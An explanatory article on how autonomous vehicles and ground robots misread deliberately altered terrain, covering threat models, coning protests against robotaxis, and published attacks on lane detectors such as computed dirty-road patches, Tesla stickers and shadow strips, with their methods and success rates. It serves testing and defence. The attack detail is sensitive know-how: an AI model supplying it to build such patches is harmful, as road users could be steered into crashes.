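# Autonomous navigation on terrain made hard for machines: how it fails, how to test it and how to defend it

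## How a machine reads the ground, and how ground can be made hard to read

Autonomous navigation is the ability of a vehicle or robot to find and follow a path without a person steering. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and farm machinery rely on it. Each has to work out from sensor data where the path runs, what is in the way and whether the surface ahead will support it. Some ground defeats these machines by its nature, such as deep snow, and some by accident, because of worn road markings or a low sun. People can also deliberately arrange ground so that a machine misreads it or cannot act on it. An artist made one widely shared picture of such an arrangement.

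### The salt circle on Mount Parnassus

On 14 March 2017, the writer and artist James Bridle laid two concentric rings of salt on a parking area on Mount Parnassus in Greece, with a car inside them. The inner ring was a solid line a few metres across, and the outer ring was a broken line. Where a road has a broken line beside a solid one, a driver on the broken side may cross and a driver on the solid side may not. Bridle (2017) explains in *Failing to distinguish between a tractor trailer and the bright white sky* that a car that follows the rules of the road may therefore drive into the circle but can never leave. Bridle lists the piece, *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017), as a performance.

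Gallery texts have tended to describe the performance as a real event. Science Gallery London writes in *Autonomous Trap 001* that "The car is trapped." But when the interviewer in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding* (2017) wondered whether somebody was hiding inside and moving the car, Bridle replied, "The car in the video is not autonomous." Bridle called it a research vehicle in VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*. Bridle's book chapter *Thinking Otherwise*, which Macmillan published in 2022, describes it as a rented hatchback with a few cheap webcams and a smartphone taped to the steering wheel. Software matched the camera views to Bridle's steering and speed, and after a couple of weeks it could keep a vehicle on the road in a simulator, but it never quite drove the real car.

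The work is therefore very weak evidence about real vehicles. No automated system drove into the circle or tried to get out, and Bridle made no comparison run without the salt. It is better taken as an argument. Bridle likened the trap to an "adversarial example", the machine-learning term for an input built to trick a model, though he pointed out that people can read this one too. But the trap holds a car only if the car's software reads the lines correctly and then treats the rule as absolute. A human driver reads the same lines and drives off, because salt in a car park has no authority. The imagined car lacks a way to doubt a marking, or permission to break a rule when obeying it leaves no exit. Bridle called it "an open question" whether the training data of commercial vehicles included such rules at all.

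### From sensor to steering

An ordinary stretch of road might have a broken line down the middle, a solid line at the edge and a sign on a pole. It might also have a puddle in the lane and, further on, a strip of fresh tar over a repaired crack.

The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) gave its sixth-generation vehicle 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Cameras record colour and brightness, and provide most of the machine's information about paint. Lidar measures distance by timing a reflected laser pulse and multiplying half the round-trip time by the speed of light. The result is correct only if the pulse travelled out and back along the same straight line. A still puddle can act as a mirror, so that the pulse never returns, or returns by way of another object and produces a point where there is nothing. Highly reflective signs can also distort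 lidar readings nearby, which is one of the problems Waymo (2026) says it redesigned its lidar to avoid.

Radar does the same job with radio waves. It measures distance and speed through rain and snow but can barely detect a painted line. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Combined with a count of wheel turns, these measurements give odometry, an estimate of the machine's own movement. The estimate assumes that each turn of a wheel moves the vehicle forward by one circumference, but on ice or loose sand a wheel can turn without moving the vehicle at all.

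Perception is the software that turns all this into lanes, obstacles, signs and drivable ground. On our stretch of road, it assumes that lines bound lanes. The tar strip can mislead it, because a long dark stripe with a wet shine can look much like a marking. Most systems also combine data from several sensors into one estimate, which engineers call sensor fusion. Waymo presents its lidar and radar as backup for when a camera's view is poor. This is a sound remedy for a dirty lens, but it helps less with a misleading line. Paint or salt has almost no height, so apart from the brightness of the lidar echo, the other sensors provide little evidence to contradict the camera.

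Localisation means estimating where the machine is and which way it points. One common method compares the poles, kerbs and markings around the vehicle with a stored map and adjusts the estimate until the two match. This works as long as the landmarks don't move. A good map can guide a vehicle where the paint has worn away, and it could also help detect a salt circle, since no map of that car park would contain one. But the designer has to decide which the vehicle should follow when the map and the markings disagree. Road crews repaint lanes every day for legitimate reasons, and a vehicle that always follows its map over the paint will eventually drive into roadworks.

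From these reports the planner chooses a manoeuvre and a path. It treats the reports as true and usually assumes that at least one permitted path exists. Bridle's circle is designed to make that second assumption false. Finally, the control software turns the path into a steering angle and a braking force. This step relies on the ground being as solid as it looks and on the tyres gripping it, but the puddle could be a centimetre deep or could cover a hole.

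Some newer designs replace most of this chain with an end-to-end planner, one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. Bridle's software was a smaller, related system. Such a network still relies on assumptions, but they are in the training data, where an engineer has a harder time finding them. When Bridle made images of what the network's layers responded to, the lines along the side of the road stood out, although Bridle had written no rule about lines. The network had learned a sensible cue in that case, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

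### Hard by nature, by accident and by design

Naturally hard ground either gives a machine too little information or really is impassable. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, lists white-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions in which even a fully automated vehicle might have to pull over and wait. Human drivers cannot manage these conditions either, so a tester should score stopping there as correct.

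Accidental confusion is different, because a person would usually cope. The tar strip and half-erased lane lines are examples. The fatal crash that gave Bridle's essay its title was also accidental, though the confusion came from above the road surface. In May 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance mode, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

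The salt circle is one example of arranged ground. Researchers have also built patches that look like road dirt and distort lane estimates, mirrors that deflect lidar pulses, and scenes that make a planner stop unnecessarily.

Accidental and deliberate hazards can look identical to a sensor. A streak of tar and a printed imitation of one may produce the same pixels, and no perception software can infer intent from them. The two kinds of hazard differ in how often and where they occur, which determines what evidence is useful for each. Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. Over that distance, its vehicles meet natural and accidental hazards at roughly the rate they occur in the company's service areas, so the mileage supports real conclusions about those hazards. It supports much weaker conclusions about an attacker who searches for the one arrangement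 of marks that makes a vehicle fail and then puts it on a bend. If a pattern arises by chance once in ten billion miles, the fleet has probably never met it, but someone who knows the pattern could lay it down in an afternoon.

### Adversarial examples and patches

Such a search is possible because of how trained networks work. During training, software adjusts the network's internal weights so as to shrink a number called the loss, which is large when the output is wrong. An attacker can run the process the other way round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image so that the loss grows. With a limit on how far the image may change, the best change δ is

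$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, f the network and L the loss. The condition under "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, each pixel may change by up to 4, which a person will hardly notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer and maximises the probability that the network assigns to it.

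Nobody can adjust every pixel of a street by four steps. An adversarial patch is instead limited in area: it can change the image by any amount, but only inside one printed or painted shape. Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google computed such shapes in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They pasted a candidate patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and improved its average effect over all of them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, writes the goal as the formula above with that average in front. The averaging matters for roads because an attacker can make a patch that works across backgrounds and angles without knowing the scene in which it will lie.

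In their best-known demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, a real picture of a toaster was pasted in at the same size, and it was much less effective than the patch. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the target network. Patches had to be larger to fool a network that the researchers had not used to compute them, and a third-party phone app was fooled only when the patch filled a significant part of the image.

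Brown and colleagues conjectured that a blob of colour can outweigh a banana because each training photograph has only one label, even when it shows many things. On this account, the network has to learn which item stands out most, and a patch can be computed to stand out more than any real object does. *DPatch* (2018) extended the idea to object detectors, which mark and label each item in a scene. A more general reason is that training adjusts the network to give correct answers on the training images, however it reaches them. The network can therefore learn any regularity that helps, including textures and colour combinations that people overlook, and a pattern can then trigger the network's response to such a cue without the object that accompanied it in training.

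These 2017 results come from photographs of a tabletop, so they establish the mechanism but show little about vehicles. A car's camera captures a patch on the road at a shallow angle and in many successive frames, and the planner that receives a wrong label may not act on it. A defence built against small changes to every pixel may give no protection against a large change in one place, and this warning from the paper applies directly to vehicles.

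### Who is left to catch the error

A misread line that would be a nuisance in a supervised vehicle can cause a crash in one that no person is supervising. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, based on which driving tasks the person and the system each perform.

| Level | What the system does | Who has to catch a misread road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; perhaps momentary emergency braking | The driver |
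| 1 | Steering or speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Steering and speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | The whole driving task, in set conditions | The system; a person takes over when it issues a request |
| 4 | The whole task and its own fallback, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | The system |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, stated in guidance current in mid-2025 that every vehicle then on sale in the United States needed the driver's full attention at all times. Drivers can catch the system's errors, but they don't always pay attention. By Bridle's account of the 2016 investigation, the Tesla's driver had gone thirty-six minutes without his hands on the wheel and ignored seven warnings. At Level 3, the person need not watch the road until the system asks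 them to intervene, and a wrong lane estimate made with high confidence would not trigger that request.

Driverless operation removes the human driver from the car, and it is no longer a pilot project. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo was running in 14 cities. *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026) put the fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles and noted that Tesla was also offering driverless rides in several cities. People can still provide some help remotely. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant uses the cameras to identify it as an empty bag, and the vehicle drives over it. An assistant could presumably release a car from a salt circle in the same way. This depends on the vehicle stopping first, because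 one that misreads its lane and keeps going does not call for assistance.

Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed a feature to do, so the level does not measure how well a system copes with difficult ground. A proper description of a system also includes its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, the domain might be freeways in fair weather with good lane markings. SAE International describes a Level 3 feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. It uses a map or the car ahead to get through a short faded stretch, but hands over to the person if the lines stay faint for longer.

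Features at Levels 3 and 4 should monitor these limits and not operate outside them. This safeguard is workable for snow or missing paint because software can detect the loss of information, but it can fail to detect arranged ground. A false line in crisp white paint on a dry road at noon meets every condition in the freeway example.

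## Deciding what to defend against and what counts as failure

A tester who works only from a system's list of permitted roads and weather will miss deliberately altered ground, such as that false white line. The tester also needs a threat model, which is a written statement of who might alter the ground, what they can do and what they hope to achieve. With it, the tester needs a measurable definition of failure, because without one almost any test result can be called a success.

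### Writing the threat model

| Who alters the ground | Access | Knowledge of the software | Must people overlook the change? | Outcome wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | The street, for a few minutes | None | No | Damage, or a stopped car |
| Protester | The street, again and again | Trial and error | No, publicity helps | A stop that people see |
| Thief | A quiet part of the route | Little | Until the vehicle stops | A stop or detour to a place where the load is within reach |
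| Competitor | Public roads, and perhaps a purchased copy of the vehicle | Possibly complete | Yes | Needless stops and a bad reputation |
| Military opponent | Ground it holds or can reach | Partial, perhaps from captured machines | Sometimes | A lost machine |

The thief's row is based only on motive. The competitor's row comes from *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which suggests that a rival company might disrupt a robotaxi service to gain an advantage. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, and aims to make the vehicle stop or give up a turn unnecessarily.

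Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, assume a much better-equipped attacker. The target is lane centring, a Level 2 feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The attacker owns the same system as the victim, fully understands how it works and has recorded the target road through its camera. The attack uses a printed patch that resembles a dirty road repair. The patch must leave the real lane lines unchanged and be darker than them, so that a driver sees nothing wrong. The attacker aims to get the car out of its lane before an attentive driver can react.

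Each test result holds only for the kind of attacker assumed in that test, so a car that copes with the cardboard boxes may still follow the patch. Randomly placed obstacles represent only an attacker who knows nothing about the software. If the attacker may know the software, the testers also need the code and time to search it for weak points.

An entry for a city robotaxi might describe one person who knows nothing about the software, can put ten cones around a stopped car in full view of the street, and wants the car to stay there until staff arrive. The defence passes if the car drives away or gets effective remote help within two minutes in 95 of 100 trials. These figures are illustrative, but an entry this specific lets testers show that a defence has failed, which they could not do with a promise to be "robust to obstruction".

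### The public record

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running up to a driverless car, placing a cone on it and leaving after checking that it was empty. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed put, as it normally would until someone removed the cone. KQED attributes dozens of such incidents to the group over a few months. The group objected to the city being used as a testing ground, and its campaign began before California's regulator voted to let Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, expand their services.

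The true number of incidents is uncertain. Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) reports that neither company disclosed how many cars protesters had coned since the vote, though Cruise said that incidents had fallen. The companies also did not answer KQED's question about why a cone works. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* explains that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that it must not pass. If so, the software recognised the cone correctly but misinterpreted it, much as the imagined car does in Bridle's salt circle. Although a cone on a bonnet is not strictly altered ground, a threat model that left it out would miss the best-documented attack.

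A case in Denver in autumn 2026 came closer to the circle. A man repeatedly stopped his Toyota in front of Waymo vehicles, placed cones around them and threw eggs. Waymo attributed about 30 incidents to him, all since it began service there in September. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he sometimes left the vehicles penned in by the cones, which suggests that the cones could hold a vehicle without the Toyota. Jalopnik puts the cost to Waymo at about $2,000 so far. Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would total $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 incidents.

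Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that a passenger was inside during one attack and that prosecutors at first declined to bring charges because they saw no damage. They later began collecting evidence of possible damage, but an operator still can't count on the law to deter someone who only holds a car in place.

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalising several Waymos. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that he allegedly put a cone on one vehicle's sensors and caved in another's windscreen. Attacks can also lead an operator to suspend service in part of its territory, even if no vehicle misreads anything. Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* reports that Waymo suspended service across large parts of downtown San Francisco and the Mission district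 during protests in June 2025, in which people burned Waymos in Los Angeles.

This press coverage contains no confirmed case of anyone laying a malicious road patch to attack the public. Sato and colleagues presented their patch as a new kind of attack, not one they had found in use. They mention an earlier demonstration in which researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on a surface without markings. The absence of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance, since investigators could mistake a crash caused by a covert patch for an ordinary one.

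### Obstacles to robots in war

An army has stronger reasons than a protester to stop a machine, and the war in Ukraine has many machines to target. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 19,940 in July, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*. Mukhina (2026) reports 31,398 for October in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*.

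Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, writes for the Modern War Institute that Russian drones destroy most of the robots Ukraine loses. Drones also beat back the assault described in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Ordinary ground also causes some failures. The robot in Mukhina's report was stuck in mud until two passing cyclists pulled it out with a rope.

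Both armies also build physical obstacles. The Estonian think tank ICDS notes that anti-tank ditches, minefields and the concrete blocks known as dragon's teeth remain relevant. In Donbas, Ukrainian soldiers lay coils of barbed wire to hold back equipment and infantry, as one of them explains in Militarnyi's *Kholodnyi Yar soldiers start using ground drones to install barbed wire*. Such barriers would stop many robots, but their builders meant them for people and vehicles in general. *Counter UGV Barriers* (2025), a post on the hobby blog Think Defence, proposes lighter wire and smaller ditches specifically against uncrewed ground vehicles, but documents no use of them.

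None of this English-language coverage describes an attempt to deceive a ground robot's sensors. One likely reason is that people steer many of these machines over satellite, radio or fibre-optic links, which leaves less software to deceive. Even without deception, operators can struggle to see the terrain. Rivero recalls spending nearly forty minutes driving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan because none of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit. His team's most common cause of failure was losing the signal behind buildings and ditches. A military threat model should therefore include terrain that blocks the signal, as well as terrain the robot can't cross.

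### Turning failure into numbers

Lane keeping has the clearest threshold. If a car of width C drives in the centre of a lane of width L, it can move sideways by

$$m = \frac{L - C}{2}$$

before it touches the line. Sato and colleagues calculated this margin for a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, as 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road. FHWA's *Lane Width*, guidance from the US highway agency, gives 3.6 m for a freeway lane and 2.7 to 3.6 m for a local one. Working backwards from 3.6 m and 2.7 m, both margins imply a car 2.13 m wide, so the figures are consistent. The check also shows that the local margin belongs to the narrowest standard lane. On a local road with 3.6 m lanes, the same car would have the full 0.735 m.

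Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the car crosses this margin in less than 2.5 seconds. They take this limit from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to act on it. To cover 0.735 m in 2.5 seconds, a car has to drift sideways at about 0.29 metres per second. At 65 mph, a car drifts that fast if it points just 0.6 degrees away from the direction of the lane. The angle is almost the same at 25 mph on the narrow local road, so a test that checks only for violent swerves would miss both drifts.

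The researchers chose the 2.5-second limit cautiously to avoid overstating their attack, and it is shorter than the 3 seconds used in several British and American guidelines. It is much less cautious as a standard for a defence. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. A defence that slows the drift so that departure takes four seconds would pass the 2.5-second test and still leave many drivers too little time. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so any departure that the system does not correct in time should count as a failure, however slowly it happens.

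The same geometry can apply to position error. A car that steers by a position estimate half a metre off to one side will tend to drive half a metre off course. In *Drift with Devil*, a study of false GPS signals, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculated how far sideways the car must deviate for each outcome. Here S is the width of the hard shoulder, and the car is a Lincoln MKZ, which is 2 cm narrower than the RAV4.

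| Outcome | Formula | Local road | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the lane line | (L − C)/2 | 0.295 m | 0.745 m |
| Goes beyond the shoulder | (L − C)/2 + S | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| Is entirely in the next lane | (L + C)/2 | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

A tester should compare these thresholds with the largest sustained error rather than the average error. A system whose error averages 10 cm over an hour may still be a metre out for three seconds on a bend.

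Needless stops require a different criterion, since stopping is often right. Wan and colleagues count an emergency stop, a permanent stop or an abandoned turn or lane change as a failure only when normal driving rules gave the vehicle no reason for it. They would count a stop for a box wholly off the road, but not a stop for one directly in front of the car. The practical test is to run the same scene with and without the added object and report the difference in stops per hundred passes, along with how hard the vehicle braked and how long it waited. Zero stops in 100 passes does not rule out a true rate of 3%, which would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

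A stopped machine is immobilised if it cannot move again without help. The useful measures are the time until it moves again and the kind of help it needed. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that was stuck for more than ten minutes because of cones that were not blocking its road. The car called for remote assistance twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew had to come. A simple count of stops would score this the same as a ten-second pause that the vehicle resolves alone, although it is a more serious failure. For a robot in mud, the tester can also compare how far the wheels have turned with how far the robot has moved.

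### Crude obstruction and computed attacks

People who build and test these machines have limited time and can reasonably doubt that printed patches deserve much of it. A traffic cone costs little, and using one requires no knowledge of the software. The standard patch area in Sato and colleagues' tests was 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, and the attacker had to study the victim's system beforehand. One of the San Francisco organisers told KQED that even cones were hardly needed to show how vulnerable the cars were, since the group had catalogued hundreds of blunders without them. In the war in Ukraine, drones, mines and mud have stopped robots, and no optical tricks have been reported, though this may change as the machines do more of their own driving.

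The opposing case rests on control and secrecy. Wan and colleagues point out that an adversary can choose the worst place to trigger a fault, such as a motorway ramp or the road outside a fire station. Anyone can see a cone and remove it, whereas a patch that looks like a repair may stay in place for weeks. Human drivers pass over the patch unharmed and have no reason to report it, while each vehicle running the same software may make the same mistake. Vehicles running other versions may make it too. Patches that Sato and colleagues computed for one version of a lane-detection network fooled other versions 63% of the time on average, so a software update may weaken an attack without ending it.

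The Denver case shows that repetition alone does not distinguish the two kinds of attack. Wan and colleagues' boxes are also hard to classify, because the objects are crude but a computer search found the arrangements that work. The outcome of an attack is a better basis for setting priorities. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi gains little by using a computed attack instead of a cone, so operators should deal with cones first. Testing computed attacks is most justified where a wrong steering command could injure someone and thousands of vehicles would respond to the same pattern, although nobody has yet confirmed such an attack on the public.

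## Testing how the vehicle reads lanes and road markings

Automated lane centring is a good system to test with computed patterns, because many production cars have it and a wrong output directly turns the steering wheel.

### How automated lane centring works

Sato and colleagues describe the process in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to their own cars with a dashcam. It runs through these steps 20 times a second:

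1. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, because the sky and roadside would only slow the network down.
2. A trained network estimates where the left and right lane lines run. For each line it outputs 192 points, one per metre ahead, with an uncertainty for each point and a confidence for the whole line. It also carries some information over from the previous frame, since real lines change little in a twentieth of a second.
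3. The software fits a smooth curve through each set of points.
4. It sets a desired path midway between the two curves. OpenPilot blends this with a path that the network predicts directly, and gives the more confident estimate more weight.
5. A controller calculates the steering angle that would follow the path, and the car turns the wheel towards that angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds.

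Errors in the detected lane lines directly shift the planned path. If the detected left line shifts a metre to the left at some point ahead and the right line doesn't move, the midpoint shifts by half a metre. If both lines shift a metre to the left, the midpoint shifts by the full metre. Level 2 systems of the time generally had neither lidar nor a detailed map, so they had little besides the camera image to check a bent line against.

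### A lane made from a thin white strip

Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, give the full account of the Tesla sticker work at Tencent's Keen Security Lab. Their car was a Model S with Autopilot software from 2018. They had no source code, so they traced where the car's computer stored the camera image that went into the lane detector and the lane image that came out. They could then add a mark to the camera image and check whether a lane appeared. A search program tried many marks and gave each a score:

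$$S = \frac{\text{visibility of the false lane}}{\text{visibility of the added mark}}$$

A high score means that a faint mark produced a strong lane. In one image of bare ground, the detector reported no lane. The researchers then added a digital strip equivalent to a mark one centimetre wide and less than a metre long, lighter than the ground by about 5% of the brightness range, and the detector reported a clear lane line. Across five scenes, the mark had to be brighter on dirty ground than on clean ground.

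The team then put white stickers on real ground. As the car approached them from 15 metres to 3 metres away, the detector reported a false lane in both bright and dim light. Stickers that pointed along the direction of travel worked better than ones turned by 15 or 30 degrees. In the last test, the car drove itself across a junction, where the painted lines stop. It followed the stickers 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane and kept driving in the wrong direction.

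This evidence is unusually direct because it traces the effect from a mark on the ground to the movement of a production car. However, Jing and colleagues describe a single drive and give no success rate. Their timing is also doubtful. They report that the car swerved 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, too quickly for a driver to react. A car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared to do that, which is more than ordinary road tyres can usually provide. The car did end up in the wrong lane, but the claim that no driver could have stopped it needs better support.

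Jing and colleagues blame an over-sensitive detector. A detector needs some sensitivity, because one that misses faint lines will fail on worn roads. But a real marking is typically about 10 centimetres wide, and a detector that picks up one a tenth as wide is far more sensitive than worn paint requires. Testers can measure this sensitivity by finding the narrowest and faintest strip that the system detects as a lane. Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the marks could change the car's behaviour, but replied that drivers must pay full attention and did not mention a plan to fix the problem.

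### Why a patch has to work for many frames

False lines are much less effective where real ones are present. Sato and colleagues tried every straight white line that would fit in a 12-metre stretch of marked road, and the most effective one made OpenPilot leave its lane in only 2.5% of scenarios. Their dirty road patch, a computed pattern of grey stains that leaves the real lines visible, did so in 66% of scenarios over the same length.

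Fooling the detector for one frame barely moves the car. A frame lasts 50 milliseconds, and in that time the steering wheel can turn by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the controller commands 90. Sato and colleagues calculate that this moves a car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph.

The effect grows quickly if the following frames are wrong too. The steering angle builds up, the car's heading changes faster and faster, and the sideways movement follows the heading. For a car that steers at its limit in one direction, a simple model gives the sideways distance y after t seconds as

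$$y \approx \frac{v^2\, r}{6\,w}\; t^3$$

Here v is the speed, r is the rate at which the front wheels turn, in radians per second, and w is the distance between the axles. Typically, w is 2.7 metres and the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, which makes r about 0.029. At 45 mph, the car then moves about 0.73 metres sideways in one second, roughly the whole margin in a standard highway lane. The car therefore moves more than two thousand times as far after twenty wrong frames in a row as after one.

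Keeping the detector wrong for that long is difficult because the car's drift changes what the camera sees. A pattern that bends the detected lane as intended from the centre may do nothing from half a metre to the left. Sato and colleagues solved this with one ordinary recording of the road. They converted each frame to an overhead view, inserted the patch and calculated where the car would have steered in response. They then shifted and rotated the next frame to match the new position, converted it back to the driver's view and fed it to OpenPilot. This is a closed-loop test, in which the machine's movement changes what its sensors see next. Testers can use the same method on harmless tar seams and repairs without building a digital model of the road.

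The researchers also computed patches for many views of a single frame, without including the drift. Those patches worked half the time when they were 36 metres long and never when they were 12 metres long, whereas the full method worked every time at 36 metres. A test that shows the detector separate photographs could therefore miss most of the danger.

The search for a pattern needs to know how a small change in each pixel would alter the result, and the steering controller's calculations do not supply that information in a usable form. Sato and colleagues therefore aimed at the desired path instead, with what they call a lane-bending objective. Its main part is

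$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \sum_{d \in D_t} \rho_t'(d)$$

In this formula, t is the camera frame number, ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d ahead, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope there. A path that runs straight down the lane has a slope near zero at every point. Maximising B bends the path to the left, and making B strongly negative bends it to the right. Another term penalises bright stains to keep the patch inconspicuous.

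### What the dirty road patch achieved

The main experiment used 40 ten-second recordings from Californian highways and local roads. The researchers tested attacks to the left and to the right on each recording, for a total of 80 scenarios, using the OpenPilot release of December 2019. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and two brighter ones succeeded in all of them. Successful attacks took 0.886 to 0.903 seconds on average. The patch still worked at least 88% of the time when the car started near the edge of its lane.

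In an online survey, 100 drivers looked at still images of the approach. Fewer than a quarter said they would take over even with the brightest pattern and only one second left before the car would leave its lane. At about 2.5 seconds before, the two fainter patterns led no more drivers to say they would take over than a plain, clean patch did. The respondents were not in a moving car, but the result suggests that drivers do not regard a dirty repair as a hazard.

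In all of these scenarios the patch was digital. To test whether printing would spoil the pattern, the team built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at it from a tripod. The software commanded 0.9 degrees of steering to the right without the patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the intended 23.4. The command stayed above 20 degrees at 12 light levels, from 15 to 1,210 lux. The brightest level matches midday under cloud, and strong sunlight is about a hundred times brighter. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about low sun, glare off a wet road or headlights at night.

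In a driving simulator, every run with a longer patch of 70 metres ended in a collision, either with a concrete barrier at 65 mph or with an oncoming truck at 45 mph. Without the patch, the car strayed by less than 2 centimetres on average.

The last experiment used a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph, with cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all 10 attack runs and in none of the 10 normal ones. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but never activated. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the lane detector that the attack had corrupted.

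In these trials, the researchers replaced the detector's live output with false output recorded in the simulator, without putting a patch on the road. The trials are therefore good evidence that the car's other safety features did not catch a wrong lane estimate, but they did not test whether a printed patch can fool a moving camera. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never drove a real car over a patch, partly because OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph and they had no private track.

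### Comparing families of lane detector

OpenPilot detects lanes by fitting curves, while other detectors use different methods. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) compared four families of lane detectors. They connected one model from each family to OpenPilot's steering software and ran 40 attack scenarios based on highway recordings. In the table, "strayed" means the car moved more than 0.735 metres off course within 2.5 seconds.

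| Family and model | How it finds a line | Standard accuracy | Strayed with no attack | Strayed with patch | Strayed with drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (SCNN) | Labels every pixel as line or background | 89% | 30% | 98% | 70% |
| Row-wise (UltraFast) | Picks one position in each image row | 87% | 25% | 90% | 93% |
| Curve fitting (PolyLaneNet) | Outputs the curve directly | 72% | 5% | 78% | 48% |
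| Anchor-based (LaneATT) | Adjusts preset straight lines | 94% | 20% | 98% | 95% |

The most accurate model on ordinary images was among the easiest to push out of its lane, and the least accurate was the hardest. The field's way of measuring accuracy partly explains this. A detected point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and every point counts equally. A detector that draws lines parallel to the real ones but 25 pixels away would score zero, although the car might still drive straight. Another could score well even if its lines bend just in front of the car, where a bend matters most.

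The ranking is less reliable than the warning about the metric. Three of the four models strayed from the human driver's course in 20% to 30% of scenarios even without an attack. Sato and Chen attribute this partly to errors in the motion model and to drivers who did not keep to the centre. All four models were also trained on a different set of road images, so their steering was already poor. PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which helps on a straight highway but could be dangerous on a bend.

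PolyLaneNet's apparent resistance also depended on which model the attack was computed for. Lines computed for PolyLaneNet itself moved it off course 48% of the time, but lines computed for LaneATT did so 90% of the time. The search against PolyLaneNet had missed weaknesses that the LaneATT lines exposed. A tester who sees few failures with one search method should also try patterns computed for other models before calling a detector robust.

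### Bright strips inside shadows

Sunlight passing through slots in a canopy or fence leaves bright strips within its shadow, and these can act as false lines without any paint or stickers. MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024) studied this attack in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*. The structure can stand on private land, so an attacker does not have to touch the road.

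The researchers drove a simulated car past such strips and ran three recent lane detectors on the images. None of the detectors identified strips one or two metres long as lane lines. When the strip lay 10 centimetres from a real line, two detectors identified it as a lane line once it was 3 metres long, and all three did once it was 5 metres long. None did so when the strip was more than three times as wide as a real marking. Two of the detectors mostly did not detect strips angled more than about 11 degrees to the lane, but the third, TwinLiteNet, detected strips as lane lines at every angle tested, up to 53 degrees.

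MohajerAnsari and colleagues also report that a 20-metre strip sent the vehicle off the road in every run above 10 mph, and strips of at least 30 metres caused collisions in 60% to 100% of runs. They assessed the shadow's effect on safety in a simulator and on a miniature road, so these figures, like the patch results, do not come from tests with a full-size car.

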